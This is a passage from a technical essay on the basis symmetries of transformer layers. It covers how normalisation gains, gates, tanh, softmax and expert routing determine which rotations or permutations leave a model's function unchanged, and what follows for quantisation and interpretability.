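The matrix W absorbs Uᵀ. If no other layer has an output gain, the analyst can also rotate the stream by Qᵀ and fold that rotation into the other matrices. The layer then adds Σ Norm(UᵀWz), where Σ acts as an ordinary output gain with its diagonal entries as the gains. In a single layer, therefore, requiring the gain to be diagonal loses no generality, because a suitable choice of basis reduces any dense matrix to that form.

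With several such layers, layer ℓ has its own decomposition Gℓ = QℓΣℓUℓᵀ. Each writer can absorb its own Uℓᵀ, but all the layers share one stream, which has only one basis. The analyst can therefore make every Gℓ diagonal only if a single rotation of the stream works for all of them. Such a rotation exists exactly when the matrices GℓGℓᵀ commute with one another, because symmetric matrices share an orthogonal basis of eigenvectors exactly when they commute.

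For example, suppose one layer has gains (2, 1) along the coordinate axes and another has gains (1, 3) along axes turned by 45 degrees. GGᵀ is diag(4, 1) for the first layer and has rows (5, −4) and (−4, 5) for the second. These matrices do not commute, so no basis for the stream makes both layers' gains diagonal. A network with diagonal gains therefore cannot contain this pair of layers, whatever its weights.

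Counting parameters confirms the argument. After the writer absorbs Uᵀ, a dense G has d(d + 1)/2 free parameters, as many as a symmetric matrix. Choosing a basis for the stream removes d(d − 1)/2 of them, but only once for the whole network. With one layer, this leaves d parameters, as many as a diagonal gain has. Each further layer adds d(d + 1)/2 parameters if G is dense, but only d if it is diagonal.

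The division puts every output on a sphere of radius √d, and the gain stretches that sphere into an ellipsoid. In a model with diagonal gains, the ellipsoids of all the layers have their axes along the same d directions. Rotating the stream and storing the dense matrices Q diag(γ) rotates all the ellipsoids together, so they still share their axes. An analyst with only the rotated copy could recover the original directions from what the layers add to the stream, provided that the gains differ enough. In this sense the axes are a property of the function and not just of how the weights are stored. They can't be recovered this way with LayerScale, because the output of an unnormalised writer is not confined to a sphere.

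PreAffine is slightly more permissive. Suppose a dense matrix replaced λ at every normalisation. Before the normalisations fix a notion of length, the analyst may use any invertible change of basis, not just a rotation. By a standard result, one such change can make two weighted lengths diagonal at the same time. Requiring the matrices to be diagonal is therefore no restriction with two normalisations, but it is one with three.

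An output gain ties a trained model to its coordinates more strongly when its learned values differ more. If two coordinates have nearly equal gains in every layer, mixing them changes the function very little.

### Gains on normalised queries and keys

Some models, including the Qwen3 family, also normalise queries and keys before comparing them. Let q̂ and k̂ be a query and a key in one attention head after the division, and let γ_q and γ_k be the gains that follow. If position does not enter, the attention score is

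(γ_q ⊙ q̂)ᵀ(γ_k ⊙ k̂) = q̂ᵀ diag(γ_q ⊙ γ_k) k̂.

Neither gain can be folded back into W_Q or W_K, because the normalisation divides between the matrix and the gain, and no matrix follows the gains before the score is computed. The score depends only on the product of the two gains at each coordinate. With γ_q = (2, 1) and γ_k = (0.5, 1), both products are 1, so the gains cancel and rotating q̂ and k̂ together leaves the score unchanged. With γ_k = (1, 1), the products are 2 and 1. The score is then 4 when the query and key both equal (1.41, 0), but 2 when they both equal (0, 1.41). A rotation can therefore mix two coordinates without changing the score only if their products have the same absolute value.

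These gains single out axes inside a head, but they don't restrict the basis of the residual stream, because W_Q and W_K cancel any rotation of it before the gains apply. The diagonal form also restricts the model less here than it does for output gains. If a dense matrix stood between q̂ and k̂, W_Q could absorb one of its orthogonal factors and W_K the other, leaving a diagonal matrix. Heads with their own queries and keys can use different axes.

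Rotary position embeddings change the result, because they turn each pair of coordinates after the gains and before the score. The score then depends on the relative angle φ between the query's position and the key's. Suppose that a pair has the gains (a, b) in the query and (a′, b′) in the key. The matrix between the two halves of that pair is

diag(a, b) R(φ) diag(a′, b′),

where R(φ) is the rotation by φ. Its rows are (aa′ cos φ, −ab′ sin φ) and (ba′ sin φ, bb′ cos φ). The products ab′ and ba′ now matter as well, and the gains no longer combine into one vector. Take the gains (2, 1) and (0.5, 1), which cancelled before. At φ = 0 the matrix is still the identity. At 90 degrees it has the rows (0, −2) and (0.5, 0), whereas a plain rotation would have (0, −1) and (1, 0).

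Like the key scales of (IA)³, a gain therefore passes through the position rotation only if it is equal on both coordinates of the pair. Li and colleagues add that when several query heads share one key head, a scale can move from the queries to the keys only if it is the same for every query head in the group.

An analyst therefore needs to know which coordinates form a pair. *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) describes a common layout that pairs each coordinate with the one half the head dimension later, while other implementations pair adjacent coordinates. In the full-attention layers of Gemma 4, only the first quarter of the pairs rotate with position. The remaining coordinates follow the simpler rule that only the products of the gains matter.

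The table shows which changes of basis W_Q and W_K can absorb when the gains stay fixed, their products all differ in absolute value, and each pair rotates at a different speed.

| Treatment of queries and keys | Without rotary positions | With rotary positions |
|---|---|---|
| No normalisation | Every invertible matrix | A rotation and a scaling within each pair |
| Normalisation without gains | Every orthogonal matrix | A rotation within each pair |
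| Normalisation with unequal gains | Sign flips of single coordinates | Sign flips of whole pairs |

In the first row, the queries need the inverse transpose of the change applied to the keys. In the other rows, both get the same matrix. An analyst also can't swap two pairs, because their speeds differ, so a pair's place in the list is meaningful, unlike the numbering of neurons behind a ReLU.

*WUSH-KV* (Chen, Egiazarian and colleagues, 2026) derives the last entry of the table, sign flips of whole pairs. It notes that more changes are possible if the gains can change too. For example, a quarter turn within a pair works if the pair's two gains swap places in both the query and the key. An analyst can also multiply both key gains of a pair by some number and divide both query gains by it.

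van Breugel, Bondarenko and colleagues (2025), in *FPTQuant*, prove that rotations and scalings within pairs are valid for models without query and key normalisation. Their theorem also admits reflections, which is a mistake, because a reflection reverses the direction in which the position rotation turns. They add that the same transform remains valid with an RMSNorm if and only if the RMSNorm has no separate gain for each coordinate. This condition needs correcting in two ways. It is too strict about rotations, which also pass when the gain is equal within each pair. It is too generous about scalings, because scaling one pair more than another changes the divisor, with or without a gain.

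### How quantisation methods deal with these gains

Methods that rotate a model before quantisation, which stores its numbers in only a few bits, depend most on these symmetries. For the stream, *PrismQuant* (2026) and *ConQuR* (Thrash, Abbasi and Kolouri, 2026) follow *QuaRot* in folding the gains into the readers before rotating. This recipe does not cover Gemma 4 or Olmo 3.1 as it stands, because their output gains have no neighbouring reader. *ConQuR*'s experiments use only Llama-2 and Llama-3 models, which have no output gains.

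*Astro* (2026) objects to rotation methods because fusing a rotation at a normalisation layer turns an entry-by-entry operation into a dense linear layer, whose parameter count grows as d². The objection has little force for pre-norm gains, because the rotation can pass through the normalisation once the gain is folded into the weights that read its output, as *Astro* acknowledges. It does apply to output gains and PreAffine. Under an arbitrary rotation Q, a model with output gains needs the dense matrix Q diag(γ) after each normalised output, and a model with PreAffine needs diag(λ)Qᵀ before each division.

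A structured rotation would take much less computation. In *QuaRot*, Ashkboos and colleagues use Hadamard matrices, which have entries of equal magnitude, and a fast algorithm multiplies by one in about d log₂ d operations. For a stream of 4,096 coordinates, that is roughly 49,000 operations, compared with 16.8 million for a dense matrix. A model could apply its output gain in the original axes and then rotate the result with a Hadamard matrix before the addition. This keeps the function exact, but the rotation remains an extra step instead of being folded into the weights. Replacing each vector of gains with a single number, as Yukhimchuk and colleagues did for pre-norm models, would also restore the symmetry, but it changes the function and requires retraining.

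For queries and keys, most of the methods avoid the problem by changing the basis after the position rotation. The score is then the product qᵀk, which stays the same when k becomes Tk and q becomes T⁻ᵀq, for any invertible matrix T. No weight matrix is adjacent to this point, so the change of basis can't be folded into the weights and the model has to apply it at run time. *QuaRot* applies a Hadamard matrix to the queries and keys of each head here. Chen and colleagues use a general invertible matrix fitted to data. They considered placing it before the position rotation, but then the correction would depend on each stored key's position, and the model would have to restore every stored key at every step. With the matrix after the rotation, the model transforms only the new query and key.

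More can be folded in models without query and key gains. *QuantMLA* (2026) folds a rotation and a scale for each pair into the weights before the position rotation, as *FPTQuant* does. *MeRoTune* (2026), a method for merging models, restricts its learned transforms to the same form. The question does not arise in *PrismQuant*, which gives the keys no extra rotation after the position embedding.

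Values are easier to handle because they undergo no position rotation. Ordinarily, any invertible change of basis can be applied to a head's values, because W_V can absorb the matrix and the attention writer can absorb its inverse. Chen and colleagues fold their value transform this way. *Pipeline-Native Transformers* describes an optional RMSNorm on the values that has no learned gain. With that normalisation, only orthogonal matrices can be folded, but these include every rotation of the head's coordinates.

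## Gates and coordinatewise nonlinearities on the residual stream

Unlike a gain, a gate computes its multipliers for each input, so no fixed matrix can replace it. In feed-forward and attention layers, dense matrices separate the gate from the residual stream, so the stream can still be rotated. Some recent designs apply a gate, or a function such as tanh, with no matrix between it and the stream, which ties the stream to particular axes.

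### Why a gate does not fold

A gate multiplies a vector u entry by entry by g(x), where x is the layer's input. If a linear map W comes next, the result is

W(g(x) ⊙ u) = W diag(g(x)) u.

A gate g depends on the input, so W diag(g) can't be computed once and stored, as W diag(γ) can for a fixed gain γ. For example, let W = (1, 1), and suppose that two inputs produce the same u = (3, 4) but different gates, (1, 0) and (0, 1). The outputs are 3 and 4, but a fixed matrix applied to u would give the same output for both inputs.

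A gate can be folded into the weights if its output doesn't depend on its input. When g(x) = σ(W_g x + b_g) and W_g is zero, the multipliers σ(b_g) are constants, so they can be folded in like any other constant gain.

An operation that can't be folded into the weights doesn't necessarily single out coordinates. The division in RMSNorm also depends on the input, but it commutes with every rotation because it multiplies all the coordinates by the same number. Most gates multiply different coordinates by different numbers, so they do single out coordinates.

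### Which changes of basis pass an entry-by-entry product

The product g ⊙ v takes two vectors, and each could have its own change of basis. The test therefore asks for which invertible matrices A and B some matrix C satisfies

(Ag) ⊙ (Bv) = C(g ⊙ v) for all g and v.

If R is a 45-degree rotation, no matrix C satisfies (Rg) ⊙ (Rv) = C(g ⊙ v) for all g and v. For example, let g = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1). Then g ⊙ v = (0, 0), so the right side is zero for every C. But Rg = (1, 1)/√2 and Rv = (−1, 1)/√2, so the left side is (−0.5, 0.5).

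Applying the same idea to every pair of coordinates shows what does pass. Let eⱼ be the vector with a 1 in coordinate j and zeros elsewhere.

1. If j and k differ, eⱼ ⊙ eₖ is zero, so (Aeⱼ) ⊙ (Beₖ) must be zero too. In terms of entries, aᵢⱼbᵢₖ = 0 for every row i.
2. Row i of A has some non-zero entry aᵢⱼ, because A is invertible. Then bᵢₖ = 0 for every k other than j. Row i of B cannot be all zeros, so bᵢⱼ is not zero.
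3. Since bᵢⱼ is not zero, the condition in step 1 also forces aᵢₖ = 0 for every k other than j.

Each row of A therefore has one non-zero entry, and the same row of B has its only non-zero entry in the same column. Invertibility puts the entries of different rows in different columns. With P for the permutation and a and b for the scaling factors,

A = diag(a)P, B = diag(b)P, C = diag(a ⊙ b)P.

The two vectors must be permuted in the same way, but their scalings can differ and can be negative. Allowing the changes of basis to add constant vectors gives no more options, because setting g or v to zero shows that the constants must be zero.

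Bürgisser and Ikenmeyer (2010), in *Geometric Complexity Theory and Tensor Rank*, prove the same result for complex vectors while studying how many multiplications a matrix product requires. They also prove the converse, that the entry-by-entry product is, up to a constant factor, the only bilinear operation of its size that all these changes of basis leave unchanged. The product and its axes therefore determine each other, much as ReLU and its axes do.

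A gain escapes this restriction because the equation has to hold for only one g.

### What stays free in SwiGLU

SwiGLU is the usual gated feed-forward layer in current language models:

W_down( SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x) ).

The vector W_up x goes straight into the product, and W_gate x goes through SiLU first. Write z for W_gate x, v for W_up x and σ for the function on the gate. A change of basis now has to satisfy

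σ(Az) ⊙ (Bv) = C(σ(z) ⊙ v).

Setting v = eₖ in row i gives σ((Az)ᵢ)bᵢₖ = cᵢₖσ(zₖ). If bᵢₖ is not zero, (Az)ᵢ can depend only on zₖ. Row i of A and row i of B therefore each have a single non-zero entry, in the same column, as before. We then need to find, as in the test for ordinary activation functions, each scalar a for which some b satisfies σ(az) = bσ(z) for every z. For SiLU, only a = 1 and a = 0 work, and a = 0 is ruled out because it would make A singular.

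| Function on the gate | Scalings of W_gate x that pass | Scalings of W_up x that pass |
|---|---|---|
| None | Any non-zero | Any non-zero |
| ReLU | Any positive | Any non-zero |
| SiLU, GELU or sigmoid | None | Any non-zero |

In every row, the hidden units can also be reordered, provided both vectors use the same order. Shirodkar (2026), in *Dead-Direction Conditioners*, proves that W_up can be rescaled against W_down by a separate positive factor for each unit, and that W_gate cannot. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) allows any non-zero factor, which adds sign flips, and *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) also leaves W_gate out of the rescaling. Shirodkar points out that a SwiGLU layer has as many free scaling factors as a ReLU layer of the same width, one per unit, but they act on a different pair of matrices.

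If one row of W_up is doubled, halving the matching column of W_down restores the output exactly. Doubling a row of W_gate instead multiplies SiLU's output by 2.41 when its original input z is 1 and by 0.89 when z is −1, so no single change to the column of W_down corrects both.

Flipping the signs of row i of W_up and column i of W_down reverses the sign of a SwiGLU neuron's hidden value on every input but leaves the function unchanged. The sign of that value on French text, for example, is therefore meaningful only together with column i of W_down. The sign and size of the gate's input zᵢ are not arbitrary in this way.

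The derivation assumes that z and v can take any values, but in a real layer both are computed from the same lower-dimensional x. Particular weights can therefore allow additional transformations that leave the layer's output unchanged. For example, if two units have identical rows in W_gate, their gates are always equal, so any invertible 2 × 2 matrix can mix their rows of W_up if its inverse is applied to their columns of W_down.

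Units can be reordered because the rows of W_gate can be permuted along with those of W_up. A fixed gate matrix can remove this freedom. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) studies the function η(Fx) ⊙ x, where η is the sigmoid and F is a fixed square matrix. If all of F's entries are different, no permutation except the identity commutes with this function, so the order of the coordinates matters.

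None of this restricts the residual stream. As in the invariance theorem of Ashkboos and colleagues, W_gate and W_up cancel any rotation of the stream before the product, and W_down restores it afterwards. In *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design*, Lau and Su (2026) design an optimiser around the difference between the two sides of these matrices. Its updates treat the hidden side unit by unit and the stream side as a space without preferred axes. Dense language models trained with it reached lower validation loss than with AdamW.

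The restriction on the hidden side matters for quantisation methods, which often rotate the vector that enters W_down to spread out its large values. W_down can absorb the inverse rotation, but W_gate and W_up cannot absorb the rotation itself, because it would have to pass through the product, so the model must compute it while running. *Pushing the Limits of Block Rotations in Post-Training Quantization* (2026) counts the operations this takes in Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. Rotating separate blocks of b values, instead of all n values together, lowers the number of additions and subtractions from about n log₂ n to n log₂ b. For the 14,336 hidden units in a layer of Llama 3.1 8B, blocks of 32 would reduce about 198,000 operations to 72,000.

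Layers with the same symmetry group can behave differently in training. A sigmoid gate allows the same changes of basis as a SiLU gate, but when Qiu and colleagues swapped one for the other in a two-billion-parameter model, the largest activation fell from 6,000 to 1,300 and the final loss rose from 1.964 to 1.975.

### One multiplier per coordinate, per head or per vector

A gate can also multiply a whole vector by one number s(x). Like ReZero's α, this number commutes with every matrix, so the gate singles out no coordinates. It still can't be folded into the weights, because s(x) changes with the input. A gate with one multiplier for each group of coordinates singles out the groups, but not the coordinates within them. It commutes with any invertible matrix that acts within the groups, but not with one that mixes groups whose multipliers are independent.

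Gated attention comes in both kinds. It multiplies the output of each attention head by numbers computed from the layer's input, before the attention writer W_O. Without a gate, W_V and W_O act as one matrix, W_O W_V, and the basis of the values between them is arbitrary. With one multiplier per head, the product becomes s W_O W_V and the basis remains arbitrary. With one multiplier per coordinate, it becomes

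W_O diag(g) W_V = g₁o₁v₁ᵀ + g₂o₂v₂ᵀ + …,

where oᵢ is column i of W_O and vᵢᵀ is row i of W_V. Each coordinate of the head now contributes its own fixed pattern, which the gate turns up or down. The coordinates have become units in the same sense as the neurons of a SwiGLU layer, and only permutations with scalings pass.

*BasisKV* (2026) compresses the values that a language model stores by replacing each with a shorter vector, then uses a matrix to restore the full length. In ordinary attention this matrix can be merged into W_O, but gated attention applies a coordinatewise gate between the two. For gated attention, the method therefore fits a separate pair of matrices before the gate and compresses W_O on its own. The gate also prevents the value bias b_V from being folded into the output bias, because a head with output g ⊙ (Σₛ pₛvₛ + b_V) contributes g ⊙ b_V, which varies with the input.

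The residual stream is unaffected in all these cases, since W_V, W_O and the matrix that computes the gate can absorb its rotation. Older designs put gates on the path that carries the running vector. A highway network computes

t(x) ⊙ H(x) + (1 − t(x)) ⊙ x,

where H is the layer and t is a gate with entries between 0 and 1. The second term copies x through a gate with no matrix on either side, so at most permutations and scalings of the running vector can pass. An unnormalised network can shed a fixed scale on the skip path by a change of units, but here the units would have to change with every input. The memory cell of an LSTM, a recurrent network, has the same structure. A forget gate multiplies the cell's previous contents coordinate by coordinate, and a tanh acts on the cell before the output gate, which leaves only permutations and sign flips.

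### Gains that depend on a condition

AdaLN, the normalisation in diffusion transformers, computes its scales and shifts from a condition c, such as the current denoising step, a class label or a text prompt. A reader W receives

s(c) ⊙ Norm(x) + h(c),

if the writers have already absorbed the mean subtraction. For a fixed condition this is an ordinary gain and bias, and the reader becomes W diag(s(c)) with the extra bias Wh(c). A generator that takes 20 steps and conditions only on the step would need 20 folded copies of each reader. If the condition includes the prompt, the analyst has to fold again for every prompt.

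One rotation of the stream would have to serve all conditions at once. After a rotation Q, the analyst may pick a new reader and new scales s′(c), but the reader cannot depend on c. This works if a single matrix T satisfies

diag(s′(c))Q = T diag(s(c)) for every c.

Each entry satisfies s′ᵢ(c)qᵢⱼ = tᵢⱼsⱼ(c). Dividing the equation for j by the one for k shows that row i of Q can mix coordinates j and k only if the ratio of their scales, sⱼ(c)/sₖ(c), is the same for every condition c. PreAffine's scales must meet a similar requirement across layers. The shifts add no restriction, because the map that computes them from c can produce them in any basis.

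How strongly the scales single out a basis depends on how much the condition changes them relative to one another. If the condition multiplies all the scales by the same factor, they are the product of a fixed gain, which can be folded into the weights, and one scalar gate, which commutes with every rotation.

Bouquet and colleagues timed several transforms that cannot be folded into the weights, using one graphics processor and 4,096 tokens of 4,096 coordinates each. A full-width Hadamard transform together with four-bit quantisation took 68 microseconds. Using their learned transform on blocks of 32 coordinates instead reduced this to 24 microseconds, barely more than the 23 for quantisation alone. But small blocks limit what a rotation can do. On the image generator PixArt-Σ, a fixed Hadamard matrix on blocks of 32 scored 17.5 on FID, a measure of image quality for which lower is better.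 Rescaling individual channels scored the same, and the learned blocks scored 16.9.

### A gate on the normalised stream

GatedNorm, which Qiu and colleagues propose alongside PreAffine, puts a gate after every normalisation. With y = γ ⊙ Norm(x), the readers receive

y′ = σ(U swish(Dy)) ⊙ y,

where σ is the sigmoid and swish is another name for SiLU. D reduces y to a short vector, of 16 entries for example, and U expands it again to one multiplier per coordinate. In their two-billion-parameter model all these matrices together add 3.7 million parameters.

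The gain γ can still be folded into the weights, although its output no longer goes only into linear maps. Multiplying by γ commutes with multiplying by the gate, so γ can move past the gate into the reader, which becomes W diag(γ), and the matrix D becomes D diag(γ).

The rotation fails for a structural reason. Write g for the multipliers at some input and take γ as already folded. In a rotated stream, the gated vector should be

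Q(g ⊙ y) = Q diag(g)Qᵀ(Qy).

The reader can absorb the Q on the left, and D can absorb a rotation on the way into the gate. But Qᵀ would have to act on the other copy of y before the product, and there is no linear map there to absorb it, as W_up could in SwiGLU. For g = (0.9, 0.1) and a 45-degree rotation, Q diag(g)Qᵀ has the rows (0.5, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.5). An entry-by-entry gate has no off-diagonal entries, and a fixed reader cannot add them because they change with the input.

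Qiu and colleagues added GatedNorm to three models that differ in their attention layers. One uses linear attention, which has no softmax, and another is a hybrid that mixes linear and softmax layers.

| Attention | Loss without GatedNorm | Loss with it | Largest activation without it | Largest activation with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, gated | 1.957 | 1.951 | 2,800 | 430 |
| Linear | 1.933 | 1.929 | 510 | 110 |
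| Hybrid, gated | 1.921 | 1.918 | 1,100 | 780 |

The differences in loss are small but all in the same direction. In the mixture-of-experts model with 24.6 billion parameters, the average benchmark score rose from 52.7 to 54.8.

They also tried one multiplier for the whole vector, which would have preserved symmetry under every rotation. It reduced the persistently large coordinates about as much as the per-coordinate gate did, but the model performed only about as well as one without a gate. They give no loss figures for this comparison. If the result holds, a single multiplier is enough to remove the need for outliers, and the per-coordinate gate improves quality because it scales coordinates differently. The per-coordinate gate also depended on the sigmoid: replacing it with tanh, SiLU or no function made the outliers unstable during training. With a single multiplier, the same replacements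 made training diverge.

GatedNorm ties the architecture to its coordinates but makes them look more alike. Coordinate 304 no longer stands out in the larger model. Among the ordinary gains, the one furthest from 1 is 0.73, compared with 0.004 in the model without GatedNorm. An analyst who judged only by outliers would conclude that the gated model had the less privileged basis, even though its stream is the one that cannot be rotated. Quantisation methods lose the free rotation but need it less. Rounding weights and activations to four bits lowered benchmark accuracy by 1.2 points in the gated model and 1.5 points in the model without GatedNorm.

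### Dynamic Tanh and its successors

Dynamic Tanh removes the normalisation altogether and replaces it with

γ ⊙ tanh(αx) + β,

where α is a single learned number and tanh acts on each coordinate. The gain and bias at the end fold into the readers exactly as LayerNorm's do. The part that doesn't fold is now tanh instead of a division, and this changes which rotations pass. RMSNorm puts every vector on a sphere, which looks the same from all directions. Tanh squeezes every vector into a cube, and the only rotations and reflections that map a cube to itself are those that reorder the axes and flip their signs. Take α = 1 and the vectors (2, 0) and (4, 0). Tanh turns them into (0.964, 0) and (0.999, 0). After a 45-degree rotation it produces (0.888, 0.888) and (0.993, 0.993). A matrix B that connected the two cases would have to multiply the first vector's length by 1.30 and the second's by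 1.41, although they point in the same direction.

Since all layers share one basis for the stream, a single Dynamic Tanh restricts the whole model to permutations and sign flips. The only other allowed change is to multiply the entire stream by a constant and divide every α by it, provided no other operation on the stream prevents this.

Reports differ widely on how well such models work. In *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026) describe Dynamic Tanh as competitive in several transformer settings, citing the 2025 paper by Zhu and colleagues that introduced it. Qiu and colleagues got much worse results with their two-billion-parameter language model. Training diverged at the learning rate used for the normalised model. They tried four lower rates for each variant, and Dynamic Tanh without gates converged only at the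 lowest.

| Gates in both models | Loss with RMSNorm | Loss with Dynamic Tanh | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.964 | 2.216 | 0.252 |
| Gated attention | 1.957 | 2.041 | 0.084 |
| Gated attention and a gate after each normalisation or tanh | 1.951 | 1.969 | 0.018 |

Qiu and colleagues give the first difference as 0.259, measured from the normalised model with gated attention (1.957). Either figure is about 40 times the improvement from GatedNorm. Both accounts can be right, because the settings differ and Qiu and colleagues describe tuning only the learning rate. Their result shows that Dynamic Tanh is not a safe replacement in every language model.

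Qiu and colleagues attribute the gap to the loss of rescaling. In RMSNorm, a large value in one coordinate shrinks all the others, which tanh cannot do. The last two rows of the table support this explanation, because the gates supply rescaling by other means and close most of the gap. They do so even though the gate after each tanh itself treats coordinates separately, so the lost rotations are probably not the cause. Bird's isotropic tanh, which compresses only a vector's length, would keep every rotation and let one large coordinate shrink the others.

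Later work has looked for better bounded functions of single coordinates to replace normalisation. Kanavalau and colleagues name one example, Derf. The choice of function matters little to whether the coordinate axes are singled out, because the theorem of Godfrey and colleagues on activation functions covers nearly any nonlinear function applied to each entry. A rotation that mixes coordinates therefore cannot pass through these newer functions either.

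Kanavalau and colleagues take the opposite route and end with an operation that folds completely. Their TaperNorm blends a normalisation with a fixed gain:

g γ ⊙ Norm(x) + (1 − g)c γ̃ ⊙ x.

Although g is called a gate, it depends only on the training step, not on the input. It stays at 1 while the learning rate warms up, then falls gradually to 0. The constant c is chosen so that the two branches match when g starts to fall. Once g reaches 0, only c γ̃ ⊙ x remains, and the scaling can be folded into the weight matrix W that reads it, giving Wc diag(γ̃).

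In language models with 1 to 30 million parameters, trained on simple stories, removing every normalisation but the last raised the validation loss by 0.7 to 1.5%, and removing all of them raised it by 0.8 to 1.8%. Text generation ran up to 1.14 times as fast with the gains kept separate and up to 1.18 times as fast with them folded into the weights. These models are far smaller than the one in which Dynamic Tanh did badly, so the results don't show which approach scales better.

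TaperNorm can enlarge the set of permitted changes of basis, which Dynamic Tanh shrinks. If the final normalisation stays, the only permitted changes are still rotations and overall rescaling. If it is removed, only linear maps and additions act on the stream, so any invertible matrix is permitted. Kanavalau and colleagues found the final normalisation the hardest to remove because it fixes the scale of the scores. Without it, a model that already ranks the right word first can lower its training loss just by making the stream longer. They prevented this with a penalty on deviations from a target length. The penalty depends on lengths in the original basis, but it acts only during training, so it doesn't restrict the finished model's choice of basis.

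## Routing and competition between coordinates

Tanh limits each coordinate separately, whereas a softmax or a router compares coordinates, so the effect of one depends on the size of the others. These comparisons also rule out most rotations, but the units they single out are often whole sub-networks, such as experts or attention heads, rather than single neurons.

### What passes through a softmax

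Softmax turns a list of scores into positive weights that sum to one:

softmax(x)ᵢ = exp(xᵢ)/(exp(x₁) + … + exp(xₙ)).

Reordering the scores reorders the weights, and adding the same number to every score leaves them unchanged, which is why a key bias can drop out of attention. That number can even depend on the input, so any invertible matrix of the form

A = P + 1vᵀ

passes the test with B = P. Here P is a permutation, 1 is the column of ones and v is any vector, so that Ax is Px with vᵀx added to every entry.

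No other invertible matrix passes. Suppose softmax(Ax) = B softmax(x), and write aᵢ for row i of A and yⱼ for exp(xⱼ). Dividing output i by output k cancels the denominators:

exp((aᵢ − aₖ)x) = (bᵢ₁y₁ + … + bᵢₙyₙ)/(bₖ₁y₁ + … + bₖₙyₙ).

The left side is a product of powers of the y's. A ratio of two such sums can equal a product of powers only if the sums are proportional or have one term each. Proportional sums would make rows i and k of A equal, which is impossible for an invertible matrix. The ratio is therefore yⱼ/yₘ for some j and m, and aᵢ − aₖ has a 1 in place j, a −1 in place m and zeros elsewhere. Each row of A is then a row of a permutation matrix plus one vector shared by all rows. The same result holds if B can add a constant, because the weights sum to one and B can absorb it.

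With two scores, the softmax weights depend only on the difference x₁ − x₂, so (0, 0) and (1, 1) both give (0.5, 0.5). A 45-degree rotation leaves (0, 0) in place but sends (1, 1) to (0, 1.41), whose weights are (0.20, 0.80). A matrix B that converted the old weights to the new ones would have to send (0.5, 0.5) to both (0.5, 0.5) and (0.20, 0.80), so no such matrix exists.

The same holds for a language model's final scores. Adding the same vector to every row of the unembedding shifts every score by the same amount and leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a word's score has meaning only relative to other words' scores.

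### A mixture-of-experts layer, one space at a time

DeepSeek-V3 is a typical large mixture-of-experts model. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives these steps for a token with layer input u.

1. The router multiplies u by a matrix W_r with one row per expert, and a sigmoid turns each result into a score.
2. The layer adds a balancing bias to each score and selects the eight experts with the largest sums. During training, the bias of an overloaded expert falls and that of an underloaded one rises.
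3. Dividing the eight original scores, without the biases, by their sum gives the weights gᵢ.
4. The eight experts and one that is always on process the same u. The layer multiplies the output of each selected expert by its gᵢ and adds everything to the stream.

Routing gives the residual stream's axes no special role. In the invariance theorem of Ashkboos and colleagues, the router counts as one more reader of the stream, and the selection and the weights gᵢ are part of the function φ between readers and writers. A rotation Q turns W_r into W_rQᵀ, so the scores stay the same and the same experts run. In the first few layers of DeepSeek-V4, the stream doesn't affect the selection, because a fixed hash of the token's ID picks the experts (*DeepSeek-V4* (2026)).

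A normalisation gain in front of the layer scales the input to both the router and the experts, so an analyst has to fold it into all of them. Suppose the normalised vector is (1, 1), the gain is (2, 0.5) and the router's rows are (1, 0) and (0, 3). The scores before the sigmoid are 2 and 1.5, so the layer runs expert 1. If the analyst folds the gain into the experts but not the router, the scores become 1 and 3, and the layer runs expert 2 instead. In a DeepSeek-V3 layer, the fold changes the router and the W_gate and W_up matrices of 257 experts, which is 515 matrices in total.

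The scores form a different space, in which the axes matter. Score 7 decides whether expert 7 runs, and a mixture of scores 7 and 8 corresponds to no expert. Reordering the rows of W_r, the biases and the experts together still leaves the layer's function unchanged. In *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures*, Tran, Bui and colleagues (2025) consider layers whose weights come from a softmax over the selected scores. They prove that if two such layers compute the same function, they differ only in the order of the experts and in one vector added to every router row (the v of the softmax derivation), with one number added to every router bias. The proof assumes that at least two experts run per token and excludes degenerate cases such as duplicate experts. It considers only the function each expert computes, so the neurons inside an expert can also be reordered. With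 only one expert per token, the weight is always 1, so multiplying the whole router by a positive number also changes nothing.

Adding the shared vector does change the expert weights in DeepSeek-V3, because the router outputs pass through a sigmoid. Two selected experts with router outputs 2 and 0 get weights of 0.64 and 0.36. Adding 2 to both outputs changes the weights to 0.53 and 0.47. An analyst can still shift the balancing bias by the same amount for all experts, since it is used only to compare them. Experts also can't be renumbered freely in DeepSeek-V3. To reduce communication, the layer limits each token to experts on at most four machines, which it chooses by their experts' highest scores. Moving one expert to another machine's group can therefore change the selection. DeepSeek-V4 drops the four-machine limit.

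Training leaves the experts in an arbitrary order. Tran and colleagues fine-tuned image models with a four-expert layer from different random starts and matched the experts of each pair of models by their router rows or their weights. They ranked the 24 possible orders by how low the loss stayed on the straight line between the two models' weights, and the order found by matching ranked between 2.1 and 4.6 on average. A poor order did about as badly as no matching.

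### Whether experts have recognisable roles

The architecture makes the expert a natural unit of study, but training determines whether an expert has a role that people can describe. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed evidence of such roles in *SAE Interprets MoE*. They trained sparse autoencoders, which approximate a vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, on the outputs of three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each layer has 128 experts and runs eight of them for each token. Apart from a threshold, a dictionary entry's activation is a linear function of the layer's output, which is a weighted sum of the experts' outputs. The activation therefore splits exactly into one contribution per expert plus a constant.

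These contributions are concentrated. In layer 30, the largest contributor supplied an average of 51% of an entry's positive activation, although the largest router weight averaged only 23%. In each layer, 57% to 62% of entries had exactly one expert with a share of at least 20%. Zhuo and colleagues then had GPT-5.5 describe the entries that each expert dominates and judge whether those entries fit a theme.

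| Expert in layer 30 | Theme | Entries on the theme | Entries of other experts on the theme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Java development | 86.7% | 1.9% |
| 57 | Front-end web development | 78.6% | 3.5% |
| 1 | Geometry | 78.1% | 2.0% |
| 76 | Arithmetic and polynomials | 59.1% | 6.7% |

Some experts mix unrelated topics. Expert 72, for example, combines algorithms with exercise and health. The dictionary is also an approximation, and the study covers a single model.

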